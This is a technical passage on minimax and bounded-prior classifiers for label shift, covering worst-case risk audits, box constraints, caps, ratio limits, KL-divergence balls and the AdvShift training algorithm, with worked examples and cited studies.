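| Minimax classifier | 0.77 and 3.23 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The least favourable proportions are now 28%, 44% and 28%, with the extra weight on the hard class. Switching from the balanced classifier to the minimax classifier lowers the worst-case risk by almost 10 percentage points and raises the average risk by less than one.

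The two aims also lead to different classifiers when costs are unequal. In the two-class example, if a missed positive costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1, the Bayes classifier for equal classes has a threshold of 0.20 and a worst-case risk of 0.423, all from false alarms. The minimax threshold is 0.47, where both class-conditional risks are 0.318, and the least favourable share of positives is 36%.

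Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, argue that class sizes alone are not enough to decide how much help each rare class needs, because one may resemble its neighbours more than another does. In one experiment, they cut five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to 1% of their original size. Adjusting the logits for equal class proportions, as Menon and colleagues proposed, gave an average accuracy of 72.2% across classes and 41.7% on the worst class. Choi and Seo's minimax method averaged 65.9%, with 51.5% on the worst class.

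The trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy was less favorable in some other tests. With 100 classes and a milder imbalance, average accuracy fell from 55.7% to 48.4%, while accuracy on the worst class rose from 22.2% to 24.0%, which is within the variation between runs. On a mildly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, one rival method beat the minimax method even on the worst class. An exact minimax classifier could not have lower worst-class accuracy than a rival, so at least part of the shortfall must come from imperfect training and limited data.

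A classifier's error rates can also differ between classes of equal size. Gilet, Guyomard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Multiclass Minimax Learning for Deep Neural Networks* on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in each of its 100 classes. Weighting the classes by size has no effect on such a dataset, and the error rates of a weighted classifier varied widely between classes. Replacing it with a minimax classifier significantly lowered the highest class error rate.

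*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) uses "minimax" in a different sense from this section. In the paper's problem, the adversary chooses the distribution of inputs within each class, and the learner has a limited number of examples from each. The paper's result does not mean that training on balanced classes minimises max_k R_k.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

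The minimax classifier in the running example is the best choice for a population that is half positive. If the test is for a disease that never affects more than 5% of people, the minimax classifier has an error of 0.159, almost four times the old classifier's 0.044, and protects against class proportions that will not occur. Gilet and colleagues raise this objection and respond by bounding each class proportion. Another response is to minimise regret instead of risk.

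Statisticians know the problem from simpler settings. Hoff compares two estimates of an unknown proportion, such as the chance that a coin lands heads: the observed frequency, and a minimax estimate that pulls the frequency towards one half. With 10,000 tosses, his formulas imply that the minimax estimate has the lower expected squared error only if the true proportion is between 43% and 57%. At 50%, where its advantage is greatest, its expected squared error is just 2% lower. At 10%, it is 2.7 times that of the observed frequency.

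A very hard class can also make the minimax classifier lose a lot of accuracy on the other classes for a small improvement on the hardest one. Gilet and colleagues' 2023 experiments include photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. With one of their two networks, the minimax layer raised the average test error from 0.30 to 0.54 and lowered the worst-class error only from 1.00 to 0.83. The worst-class figures are rough because the rarest class had only about 20 test images, but few clinics would accept such a large rise in average error for that improvement.

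The results on retinal scans are more favourable to the minimax version. On validation images with the training proportions, its average error was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for the original network. On a test set with equal class proportions, the minimax version did better, with an error of 0.21 compared with 0.28. But this was probably not a pure label shift, because the original network's highest class-conditional error rose from 0.35 to 0.76 between the two sets, which a change in proportions cannot cause. With 250 test images per class, the rise is too large to be chance.

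Defenders of the worst-case criterion usually answer the charge of pessimism by noting that in some deployments an opponent chooses the mix of cases. No one selects patients to make a medical test fail, but people who distribute malware try to get past detectors. If a detector recognises nine families of malware well and a tenth badly, an attacker who finds this out can send only the tenth. The largest class-conditional risk is then a reasonable forecast of the detector's error. If the classifier's risk is the same for every class, the attacker gains nothing by changing the mix.

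This reply covers fewer cases than it may seem to. An attacker who can choose between families of malware can often rewrite the code as well, which changes the distribution of inputs within a class, so the guarantee no longer holds. Attackers also tend to care about only one kind of error. A fraudster gains from missed frauds but not from false alarms, which violates the assumption in Wald's game that the bank's loss equals the fraudster's gain. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which minimises the miss rate subject to a limit on the false-alarm rate, may suit the bank better. Davenport and colleagues note that the minimax classifier amounts to a special case of this approach, in which the limit is chosen so that the two rates are equal.

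A low max_k R_k also matters to individual patients, even when the class proportions don't shift and no opponent chooses them. A patient who has the disease faces the miss rate, however common the disease is. If the worst-case risk is 0.159, the chance of a wrong result is at most 15.9% both for patients with the disease and for patients without it.

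## Worst-case risk when each class proportion is bounded

People who deploy a classifier seldom know the new class proportions exactly, but they can often rule some out. A box constraint does this with a lower bound a_k and an upper bound b_k for each class k:

a_k ≤ π_k ≤ b_k

When each class proportion is bounded, the uncertainty set U contains every list of class proportions that satisfies the bounds and sums to 1. In *Minimax Classifier with Box Constraint on the Priors*, Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2020) proposed a minimax classifier for such sets, intended for medicine, with experts supplying the bounds.

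Because the proportions sum to 1, bounds on one class also restrict the others. With two classes, a range of 5% to 30% for positives means that negatives make up 70% to 95%. If an expert adds that at least 80% of people are negative, the upper bound for positives drops from 30% to 20%. If the lower bounds add up to more than 1, or the upper bounds to less than 1, at least one bound must be wrong.

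### Auditing a fixed classifier

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the class proportions that maximize an existing classifier's risk. Every class starts at its lower bound. The remaining share of the population goes to the class with the highest class-conditional risk until that class reaches its upper bound, then to the class with the next highest, and so on until the proportions sum to 1.

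Suppose a classifier has error rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 on classes A, B and C, and an expert thinks each class proportion will stay within 10 percentage points of its training value.

| Class | Error rate | Training proportion | Bounds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 60% | 50% to 70% | 50% |
| B | 0.10 | 30% | 20% to 40% | 30% |
| C | 0.40 | 10% | 0% to 20% | 20% |

The lower bounds add up to 70%, which leaves 30% to distribute. Class C, which has the highest error rate, takes 20 percentage points and reaches its upper bound, and class B takes the other 10. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.135, compared with 0.10 at the training proportions. Without bounds, the whole population could belong to class C and the risk could reach 0.40. Filling the classes with the lowest error rates first gives the best case, 0.065.

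To see why the procedure finds the worst case, take any other proportions in the box. Some class must then have room to grow while a class with a lower error rate is still above its lower bound. Moving a little of the population from the second class to the first raises the risk, so those proportions were not the worst. (If the two error rates are equal, the move changes nothing.)

The same procedure appears in research on Markov decision processes, which model sequential decisions where each action leads to the next state with some probability. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) credits Givan and colleagues (2000) with a version of these models in which each probability is known only within an interval. To find the worst probabilities, the algorithm in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sorts the possible next states from worst to best, sets each state's probability to its lower bound, then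 raises the probabilities in that order.

The audit also shows which bounds are worth tightening. In the example, the worst-case proportion of class B lies between its bounds, so small changes to those bounds have no effect. Lowering the upper bound on class C by one percentage point shifts that point to class B and cuts the worst-case risk by 0.01 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.003. Raising the lower bound on class A by one point cuts it by only 0.0005. An expert with limited time should therefore first consider how common class C could become.

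An audit that bounds the class proportions can change which of two classifiers has the lower worst-case risk. In *Improving classification of imbalanced classes in industrial data*, Achour, Madrigal Castillo and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting defects in high-pressure hydrogen vessels. Of their 180 measurements, 75% showed little or no defect, 20% a moderate defect and 5% a severe one. Ordinary logistic regression had error rates of about 0.06, 0.80 and 1.00 on these classes, in that order. A minimax classifier with no bounds on the proportions had error rates of about 0.30, 0.52 and 0.83.

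Without bounds, the minimax classifier has a lower worst-case risk than logistic regression, 0.83 compared with 1.00. But if each proportion can move by at most 5 percentage points, the audit gives a worst-case risk of 0.30 for logistic regression and 0.40 for the minimax classifier. Logistic regression has the lower worst-case risk until the bounds allow movements of about 28 points. These figures are rough because only nine measurements showed a severe defect. They also count every mistake equally. If calling a defective part sound counts five times as much as any other mistake, the minimax classifier has the lower expected loss even at the training proportions, 0.87 compared with 1.09.

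### Designing a classifier for the box

A user who can still choose the classifier can look for the one with the lowest worst-case risk over U. Statisticians call this the Γ-minimax rule, where Γ is the traditional symbol for the set of allowed priors. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that it becomes the Bayes rule when the set contains a single prior, as when the class proportions are known, and the ordinary minimax rule when the set contains all priors, as when the proportions are unknown.

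To find the Γ-minimax classifier, maximise the Bayes risk V over the box and use the Bayes classifier for the proportions at the maximum. Call these proportions π* and the classifier δ*. For any classifier δ,

max over π in U of R(π, δ) ≥ R(π*, δ) ≥ V(π*)

The first step holds because π* is one of the populations in U, and the second because no classifier has a risk below the Bayes risk. So every classifier's worst-case risk is at least V(π*).

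It remains to show that δ* reaches this floor. If V is smooth at π*, the risk of δ* is the tangent to V at π*. Since π* maximises V over U, the slope of V at π* towards any other point of U is at most zero. The tangent has the same slope and is linear, so the risk of δ* is highest over U at π*, where it equals V(π*). If V has a corner at π*, reaching the floor may require randomising between labels, as in the unrestricted case.

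In the running example, suppose positives make up between 5% and 30% of the target population. V increases over this range, so the least favourable share is 30%. The best classifier for a known share of 30%, which has a threshold of 1.42, therefore also has the lowest worst-case error over this range. That error is 0.139, compared with 0.159 for the unrestricted minimax classifier and 0.174 for the training classifier.

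With bounded proportions, protecting against label shift also adds fewer mistakes when no shift occurs. If the share of positives stays at 10%, the bounded classifier makes 98 mistakes per 1,000 people, compared with 70 for the training classifier and 159 for the unrestricted minimax classifier. The bounded classifier has the lowest error of the three when between 19% and 40% of people are positive.

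The bounded classifier misses 28% of positives but raises false alarms on only 8% of negatives, because the bound limits how many positives there can be. The equalizer rules of the unrestricted problem make these two error rates equal. With more classes, the Γ-minimax classifier has equal risk on all classes whose worst-case proportions lie strictly between their bounds. Its risk can be higher on a class at its upper bound and lower on a class at its lower bound.

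The greedy audit can confirm that a design is optimal. In the earlier test, readings for negatives, mild cases and severe cases follow N(0,1), N(2,1) and N(4,1). Suppose the proportion of negatives is between 50% and 90%, of mild cases between 5% and 30%, and of severe cases between 2% and 15%. A natural guess for the least favourable proportions is 55%, 30% and 15%, with mild and severe cases both as common as the bounds allow. The Bayes classifier for this population has thresholds of 1.30 and 3.35 and error rates of 0.096, 0.332 and 0.257.

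An audit of this classifier assigns as much as the bounds allow to mild cases first, then to severe cases, and returns the same proportions of 55%, 30% and 15%. The guess was therefore right, and the lowest possible worst-case risk in this box is 0.191, compared with 0.220 without bounds. If the audit had returned a risk higher than the value of V at the guessed proportions, either the guess would have been wrong or the best rule would have needed randomisation.

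### Why the worst case should not be taken person by person

A cautious doctor who applies the bounds to each patient separately may choose a different label from the Γ-minimax classifier. A person with a reading of 1.7 has an 18% chance of being positive if 5% of the population is positive, and a 63% chance if 30% is. The label "positive" could therefore be wrong with a probability of up to 82%, and "negative" with a probability of up to 63%. The doctor would choose "negative" because its maximum probability of error is lower, but the Γ-minimax classifier labels this person positive.

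If the doctor decides every case this way, the threshold is 1.95 and the worst-case error within the bounds is 0.162, higher than the 0.159 of the minimax classifier that ignores the bounds. Reasoning person by person means using a 5% share of positives to evaluate one label and a 30% share to evaluate the other, although the population has only one share of positives.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes it as well known that a Γ-minimax rule chosen before seeing the data generally differs from one that minimises the worst case after each observation. According to the paper, the second approach in effect enlarges the set of priors, partly by letting the prior depend on the data. Minimising the worst case for each patient may suit a doctor who has to justify each decision separately, but it does not minimise the clinic's worst-case error rate.

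### When a bound does not help

A bound lowers the best possible guarantee only if it excludes π̄, the least favourable proportions of the unrestricted problem. If randomisation is allowed or there are no ties, the best guarantee over an uncertainty set U is the highest value of V in U.

If U contains π̄, the highest value of V in U is V(π̄), because V reaches its maximum at π̄. This is also the guarantee without any bounds, so the bounds do not improve it.

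Now suppose U excludes π̄ and any other proportions at which V is equally high. Every point in U then has a Bayes risk below V(π̄). Since the box includes its edges and V is continuous, V reaches a maximum in U, so this maximum is also below V(π̄) and the best guarantee improves.

In the running example, V peaks at 50% positives, so even a user who knows that the share lies between 40% and 60% cannot guarantee an error below 0.159, the figure for a user who knows nothing about the share. The same is true of a range from 1% to 50%. The table shows the results for other upper bounds. The lower bound is 5% in every row, but any smaller value would give the same results.

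| Upper bound on positives | Threshold | Guaranteed error | Error at 10% positives | Error at 90% positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.487 |
| 20% | 1.69 | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.346 |
| 30% | 1.42 | 0.139 | 0.098 | 0.262 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.154 | 0.124 | 0.203 |
| 50% or more | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |

V is nearly flat near its peak, so a bound that barely excludes 50% improves the guarantee only slightly. Lowering the upper bound from 50% to 40% improves the guarantee by half a percentage point, while lowering it from 20% to 10% improves it by more than four points.

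A bound on class proportions that does not lower the worst-case risk of the best available classifier can still help with an audit. If the training classifier has to stay in use, restricting the class proportions to between 40% and 60% lowers its worst-case error from 0.539 to 0.331. Such a restriction may also lower the highest possible regret.

With several classes, whether a bound helps depends on the class and on whether the bound is an upper or a lower one. In the earlier example of a device that shows an error code when it breaks, the least favourable proportions contain no broken devices. An upper bound of 5% on broken devices still allows these proportions, so the worst-case risk stays the same. A lower bound of 10% rules them out. At least a tenth of the cases are then easy to classify, and the worst-case risk falls from 0.159 to 0.143.

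### Finding the least favourable proportions by computer

With two classes, a user can find the highest point of V by trying values along the interval. With many classes this takes too long. The 2021 paper by Gilet and colleagues gives an algorithm for inputs that take finitely many values, which the paper calls profiles. For each class, the algorithm first estimates how often each profile occurs. It then starts from the training proportions and repeats these steps:

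1. Compute the Bayes classifier for the current proportions, and its class-conditional risks.
2. Record the Bayes risk if it is the highest so far, along with the proportions.
3. Increase each class proportion by an amount that depends on the class's risk. At round n, the increase is the risk times 1/n, divided by the length of the vector of risks if that length is above 1.
4. Replace the result, which usually no longer sums to 1 or respects the bounds, with the nearest point in U.

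The algorithm returns the Bayes classifier for the best proportions it has recorded. It is called a projected subgradient method because it uses the class-conditional risks, which form a subgradient of V, to choose which way to move, and because step 4 is a projection.

In the running example, one round is enough. The training classifier's error rates are 0.018 for negatives and 0.539 for positives, so the third step raises the proportion of positives relative to that of negatives. The nearest point whose proportions sum to 1 has 36% positives, and the upper bound reduces this to 30%. Later rounds also raise the proportion of positives, because their error rate still exceeds that of negatives, but the projection returns it to 30% each time.

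The steps have to shrink, or the proportions could keep jumping back and forth across the maximum, but not so fast that the search stops short of it. Gilet and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the sum of the steps to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions. The printed theorem also requires the steps to stay above some fixed positive number. This contradicts the condition on the squares and rules out 1/n, so the theorem was probably meant to require only that every step be positive.

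Gilet and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error remaining after N rounds, and suggest stopping once this limit falls below a chosen tolerance. This is impractical with steps of 1/n. For two classes and 0-1 loss, the limit would take more than 10^111 rounds to fall below 0.01. With a constant step of suitable size, the same formula gives a limit of 0.01 after 40,000 rounds. The actual error may be far smaller than the limit, as the running example shows, but users who want proof of accuracy need different steps.

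Discrete inputs also allow an exact method. The Bayes risk is a sum over profiles, and each term is the smallest of K linear functions of the class proportions, so maximising it within the bounds on the proportions is a linear programme that standard software can solve. The solution also gives the probabilities for any randomisation between labels. Whichever method finds the proportions, a greedy audit of the finished classifier gives its actual worst-case risk.

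### The Framingham experiment

Gilet and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The data covered 3,658 patients, 15% of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. The task was to use 15 clinical and biological features to predict which patients would develop the disease.

The experiment used boxes centred on the training proportions and varied their width with a parameter β, which set how far the proportions could move. At β = 0 the box contained only the training proportions, which gave the ordinary Bayes classifier. At β = 1 the box was just wide enough to include the least favourable proportions, which gave the unrestricted minimax classifier. For each β, the researchers trained the classifier on 90% of the patients and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times.

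As β increased, the gap between the two classes' error rates shrank, and the classifier became better at identifying patients who would develop the disease. The highest Bayes risk in the box also rose, reaching the minimax value at β = 1. Training took about 0.67 seconds for each β, compared with 0.01 seconds for the Bayes classifier and 0.35 seconds for the unrestricted minimax classifier, which needs a simpler projection.

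The guaranteed risk was certain to rise as the boxes grew, because each box contains all the smaller ones and a maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. The smaller gap between the classes is more informative because it shows that intermediate boxes give usable compromises on real data. But the experiment did not test the classifiers on patients with new class proportions, so it does not show how well the guarantee holds after a shift.

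Label shift may also be the wrong model for these data. The features include smoking and blood pressure, which contribute to heart disease. If heart disease becomes more common because more people smoke, the proportion of smokers within each class will probably change too.

Gilet and colleagues suggest that experts dissatisfied with the results can tighten or widen the bounds until the trade-off is acceptable. This treats the bounds as a tuning parameter, like β in the experiment. It is a reasonable way to choose between classifiers, but bounds tightened to get a better error rate are no longer evidence about the population, so the expert should audit the chosen classifier with the original bounds.

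The algorithm needs discrete features, which is its main practical limit. Even if each of the 15 Framingham features had only two values, there would be 32,768 possible profiles, and their frequencies among patients with heart disease would have to be estimated from about 550 people. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions*, a fuller account of the method, uses a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, to handle mixtures of numerical and categorical features.

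Grouping can discard information, and how much this raises the Bayes risk depends on where the cuts fall. At 50% positives, the earlier device that reports only "low", "medium" or "high" has a higher Bayes risk than the original device. At 30% positives, both devices have a Bayes risk of 0.139, because the cut at 1.5 is close to the best threshold of 1.42. A user who knows the bounds before choosing the cuts can therefore place them where they add little risk.

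Choi and Seo train a neural network, so they do not need discrete features. Their algorithm alternates between training the network for the current target proportions and moving those proportions towards the least favourable ones. Projecting the proportions onto the box after each move would probably extend the algorithm to bounded proportions. The proof for discrete features would not apply, however, because it relies on computing the exact Bayes classifier in every round.

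### Where the bounds come from

Gilet and colleagues expect experts to supply the bounds, such as an upper limit on how common a disease can be. In the running example, only the upper limit matters. A doctor who is confident that no more than 30% of patients will be positive can guarantee an error of at most 0.139 without setting a lower limit.

Experts have to bound each class's share of the people the classifier will see, which may be very different from its share of the general population. A disease that affects 2% of a town might affect a quarter of the people who come to the town's clinic with a cough. The share can also change when the clinic changes whom it tests, even if the disease stays equally common in the town.

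Several bounds are also harder to get right than one. If an expert is 95% sure of each of ten intervals, the chance that all ten are correct could be as low as 50%. To be 95% sure of all ten together, the expert needs wider intervals, and 99.5% confidence in each is enough.

A prevalence survey gives a bound with a measurable uncertainty. If a survey tests 400 people at random from the target population and finds that 30% are positive, the usual 95% interval runs from about 25.5% to 34.5%. A design that uses the upper end guarantees an error of at most 0.147, compared with 0.139 if the share were exactly 30%, so allowing for sampling error adds only 0.008. The interval does not account for other problems, such as errors in the test itself or a change in prevalence since the survey.

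Users can also compute bounds from data the classifier has already received. For example, *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) deals with confidence regions for importance weights, which convert directly into bounds on the target proportions.

### What a false bound costs

Suppose the user designs for at most 30% positives and the true share turns out to be 90%. The bounded classifier then has an error of 0.262, almost twice the guaranteed 0.139. That is about 10 percentage points higher than the 0.159 of the unrestricted minimax classifier, which assumes nothing about the class proportions, but still much lower than the 0.487 of the unadjusted training classifier.

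If the share of positives exceeds the bound, the bounded classifier's error rate rises in proportion to the excess. In the running example, its miss rate is 0.205 higher than its false-alarm rate, so each percentage point of positives above the bound adds about 0.2 percentage points of error. The bounded classifier still has a lower error rate than the unrestricted one until the share reaches 40%, so the bound can be wrong by almost 10 points before ignoring it would have been better.

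A false bound breaks the guarantee only when the true population has more of the classes on which the classifier does badly. For example, if only 1% of people are positive, the lower bound of 5% is false, but the bounded classifier's error is 0.079 and the guarantee still holds. The bounded classifier would be a poor choice at 1%, though, because the training classifier's error there is 0.023.

A tighter bound lowers the guaranteed error but can raise the error if the true proportion falls outside the bound. In the table of upper bounds above, lowering the bound from 30% to 10% reduces the guaranteed error from 0.139 to 0.070 but raises the error at 90% positives from 0.262 to 0.487. Reports of a bounded guarantee should therefore also include the largest class-conditional risk. For the classifier with the 30% bound, the error is at most 0.139 if no more than 30% of people are positive, and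 at most 0.282 whatever the share.

Under label shift, the share of people a classifier flags can show that a bound is wrong before any true labels arrive. At the upper bound of 30% positives, the bounded classifier flags about 27% of people. If it flags 40% over several thousand cases, the guarantee no longer applies, because either more than 30% of the cases are positive or the readings within a class have changed.

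### When an attacker can change the mix

The Γ-minimax guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the classifier and can choose any class mix in the box, as long as the bounds really limit what the attacker can do. The greedy audit computes the attacker's most damaging choice. Work on interval Markov decision processes makes the same assumption, as in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), where the probabilities take their worst values within given intervals.

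Past class proportions are a poor source of bounds when an attacker can change them. If spam has made up between 5% and 30% of a company's email for ten years, this range reflects how much spammers chose to send, and they may be able to send far more. A reliable bound needs a limit that the attacker cannot remove, such as a cap on how many messages the server accepts from unknown senders.

A cap on the number of messages from unknown senders may not set a fixed limit on spam's share of all messages. Suppose a company's mail server accepts at most 300 messages an hour from unknown senders, and 700 legitimate messages an hour arrive from known ones. Spam from unknown senders then makes up at most 30% of the total. At night, when only 100 legitimate messages an hour arrive, the same cap allows 75%. The company could lower the cap when legitimate traffic falls, or design the classifier for a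 spam share of up to 75%.

The same problem affects the earlier malware detector. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of legitimate files, and misses 5% of files from nine malware families and 60% from a tenth. At least 70% of files are legitimate, and the tenth family never exceeded 2% of files last year. An audit that accepts both figures as bounds gives a worst-case risk of 0.040. But the tenth family's 2% maximum only reflects what attackers chose to send. If the audit keeps only the 70% bound, the tenth family can make up the other 30% of files, and the worst-case risk rises to 0.194.

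## Limits on the class proportions taken together: caps, ratios and divergence balls

A box constraint needs a lower and an upper bound for every class. That is manageable for three grades of a disease, but not for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An expert would have to supply 2,000 bounds, and be 99.995% confident in each interval to be 95% confident in all of them together.

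Separate bounds also don't limit how many classes can reach their upper bounds at once. Suppose 1,000 classes each make up 0.1% of the training data, and an expert thinks any of them could vanish or grow to 4%. The box then includes a population of only the 25 hardest classes, at 4% each. The expert may find it plausible that one class grows fortyfold, but absurd that 25 do while the other 975 disappear.

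Each limit in this section uses a single number for all classes. The section compares them on the classifier from the earlier audit, which has error rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 on classes A, B and C. The training proportions p_k are 60%, 30% and 10%, which give an overall error of 0.10.

### A cap on every class

A common cap limits every class to the same maximum share:

π_k ≤ 1/m

If each class's share is capped at 1/m, where m is a whole number no larger than the number of classes, the greedy audit gives a share of 1/m to each of the m classes with the highest errors. The worst-case risk is then the average of those errors. With a cap of ½, it is (0.40 + 0.10)/2 = 0.25. A cap of 1 gives the unrestricted worst case, 0.40, and a cap of ⅓ allows only equal proportions, where the risk is 0.183.

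The cap does not depend on the training proportions. In the example, class A makes up 60% of the training population, so a cap of ½ excludes that population, and the guarantee could fail without any shift. If classes A and C swapped error rates, the error at the training proportions would be 0.275, above the "worst case" of 0.25. The same cap would allow a class with one in a million training cases to reach half of the population.

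A cap is easy to explain and suits balanced training data, but it only reduces how many numbers must be specified. A 4% cap on 1,000 classes gives exactly the box described above, so in the worst case the 25 hardest classes still make up the whole population.

### A ratio limit

A ratio limit ties each class to its training proportion:

π_k ≤ c·p_k

No importance weight can then exceed c. With c = 2, class C can grow to 20% and class B to 60%, which leaves 20% for class A. The worst-case risk is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15.

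This is also the average class error over the worst half of the training population. That half contains all of class C (10 percentage points), all of class B (30) and 10 points of class A, and doubling these shares gives the same worst-case proportions. In finance, the average over the worst share of outcomes is the conditional value at risk. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, apply it to class errors under the name "label conditional value at risk", and also propose a version with a different ratio for each class. They give a second formula for the same worst case:

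min over λ of [ λ + c Σ_k p_k max(R_k − λ, 0) ]

In the example the minimum is at λ = 0.05, where the formula gives 0.05 + 2 × (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.35) = 0.15. The formula helps in training because the learning algorithm can optimise one extra number, λ, along with the classifier's parameters instead of searching for the worst proportions.

A ratio limit also gives a cruder guarantee to a user who knows only the overall test error. Since π_k R_k is at most c·p_k R_k for every class, the risk after the shift is at most c times the risk before it, here 0.20.

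Xu and colleagues trained logistic regression on Covertype, a dataset of forest types with seven classes. Ordinary training gave an overall error of 0.328 and a worst-class error of 0.511. A common ratio limit changed these to 0.338 and 0.504, and separate ratios changed them to 0.398 and 0.491. Both versions improved the worst class slightly, but separate ratios raised overall error by seven percentage points. Setting c to 100 should have put almost all the emphasis on the worst class, but its error rose to 0.547, perhaps because training used 2% of the data and minimised a smooth substitute for the error rate.

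### A Kullback-Leibler ball

Caps and ratio limits are still boxes, with upper bounds that follow from one number. A divergence ball instead limits the total departure from the training proportions. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ_k π_k ln(π_k/p_k)

The divergence KL(π‖p) is zero when the two sets of proportions are equal and positive otherwise. The ball of radius ρ contains all proportions π with KL(π‖p) ≤ ρ.

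The worst proportions in the ball multiply each training proportion by a factor that grows exponentially with the class error:

π_k = p_k exp(R_k/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_j p_j exp(R_j/τ)

The positive number τ controls how strongly the weights favour classes with high errors. To see why these weights are the worst, call them π^τ. Writing out the definition of KL(π‖π^τ) and rearranging gives, for any proportions π,

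Σ_k π_k R_k = τ KL(π‖p) + τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖π^τ)

Inside the ball, the first term on the right is at most τρ. The last term lowers the risk unless π equals π^τ. So no population in the ball has a risk above τρ + τ ln Z, and π^τ reaches this value if its divergence from p is exactly ρ.

With τ = 0.2, the three weights before scaling are 0.770, 0.495 and 0.739. Dividing each by their sum gives proportions of 38%, 25% and 37%, for which the risk is 0.19 and the divergence is about 0.26. A user who starts from a radius can try values of τ until the divergence matches that radius.

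| τ | Class A | Class B | Class C | Radius of the ball | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 51% | 29% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 25% | 37% | 0.26 | 0.191 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 11% | 75% | 1.20 | 0.319 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 | 0.400 |

The last row follows from the definition, since a population containing only class k has a divergence of ln(1/p_k), which is ln 10 = 2.30 for class C. Any larger ball gives the same worst case. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) likewise derives the exponential form for "sufficiently small" balls and treats larger ones separately.

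*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) calls the worst case over a KL ball the entropic value-at-risk and points out a problem with it. If an outcome has zero probability in the reference distribution, it has zero probability in every population in the ball, however large the radius. In one of the paper's tests, the loss from such an outcome rose from 50 to 1,000 and the entropic value-at-risk did not change. For class proportions, this means that a class with no training cases cannot affect the worst case. A ratio limit has the same problem, because c times zero is zero, but a cap does not.

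Ganguly and Křetínský instead propose a ball defined by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes to turn one distribution into another. Using this ball for class proportions would require specifying a distance between each pair of classes.

### Which shifts each limit allows

The table tests seven target populations against a cap of ½, a ratio limit of 2 and a KL ball of radius 0.262.

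| Shares of A, B and C | Error | Cap ½ | Ratio 2 | KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (no shift) | 0.100 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.075 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.050 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.183 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.150 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 38%, 25%, 37% | 0.191 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
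| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.250 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The ratio limit constrains rare classes more tightly than common ones. Class C cannot exceed 20%, but class A can reach 100%. The KL ball allows class C to reach 37%, but only if classes A and B shrink by roughly the same factor.

With many classes, a box is very pessimistic because it lets the whole population concentrate in a few of them. The ball prevents this. For 1,000 equally common classes, a radius of about 0.11 lets any one class grow from 0.1% to 4%, but filling the population with 25 such classes would require a radius of ln 40, or about 3.7.

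With two classes, each of these limits is just an interval for the proportion of positives, so it has no advantage over setting an interval directly. In the running example, where 10% of the training population is positive, a ratio limit of 3 and a KL ball of radius 0.154 both allow up to 30% positives, so they give the same guarantees as an expert's upper bound of 30%.

### How AdvShift trains a network against a KL ball

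Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, AdvShift, trains a neural network to have a low worst-case loss over a KL ball of class proportions. This is an example of distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses a model by its worst expected loss over a set of distributions. Zhang and colleagues treat training as a game between the network and an adversary that chooses the class proportions π. The adversary starts with equal proportions, and each round has these steps:

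1. Draw a small batch of training examples in the usual way.
2. Multiply each example's gradient by π_k/p_k, where k is its class, as in retraining for known target proportions π, and update the network with the weighted average.
3. Estimate each class's loss from the batch.
4. If π is inside the ball, multiply each π_k by exp(η × loss of class k) and rescale the results to sum to 1. The number η sets the size of the step.
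5. If π is outside the ball, first pull it back towards p, then multiply and rescale as before. With the setting used in the experiments, the pull replaces π_k with √(π_k p_k).

Suppose the three class errors stay fixed, η is 1, the radius is 0.2 and the adversary starts π at the training proportions. Five multiplications by exp(R_k) equal one by exp(R_k/0.2), so after five steps the proportions are 38%, 25% and 37%. Their divergence is 0.26, which is outside the ball, so the sixth step includes the pull and the share of class C falls to 26%.

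The pull comes from a penalty on leaving the ball, which Zhang and colleagues use instead of projecting onto it. For 1,000 classes, a standard solver took more than a minute per projection, so a training run of 100,000 rounds would have spent over two months on projections alone. The penalised update has a simple formula because the penalty and the adversary's step size both use KL divergence.

The paper's written definition of the divergence corresponds to KL(p‖π), but its update implies KL(π‖p), and the two generally differ. If the class losses stayed fixed and the pull stayed active, the proportions would settle at values proportional to p_k exp(2ηR_k), which is the exponential form above with τ = 1/(2η). A penalty on KL(p‖π) would lead to a different form. KL(p‖π) is also infinite whenever a class disappears, so a ball defined by it could never include a population without class C.

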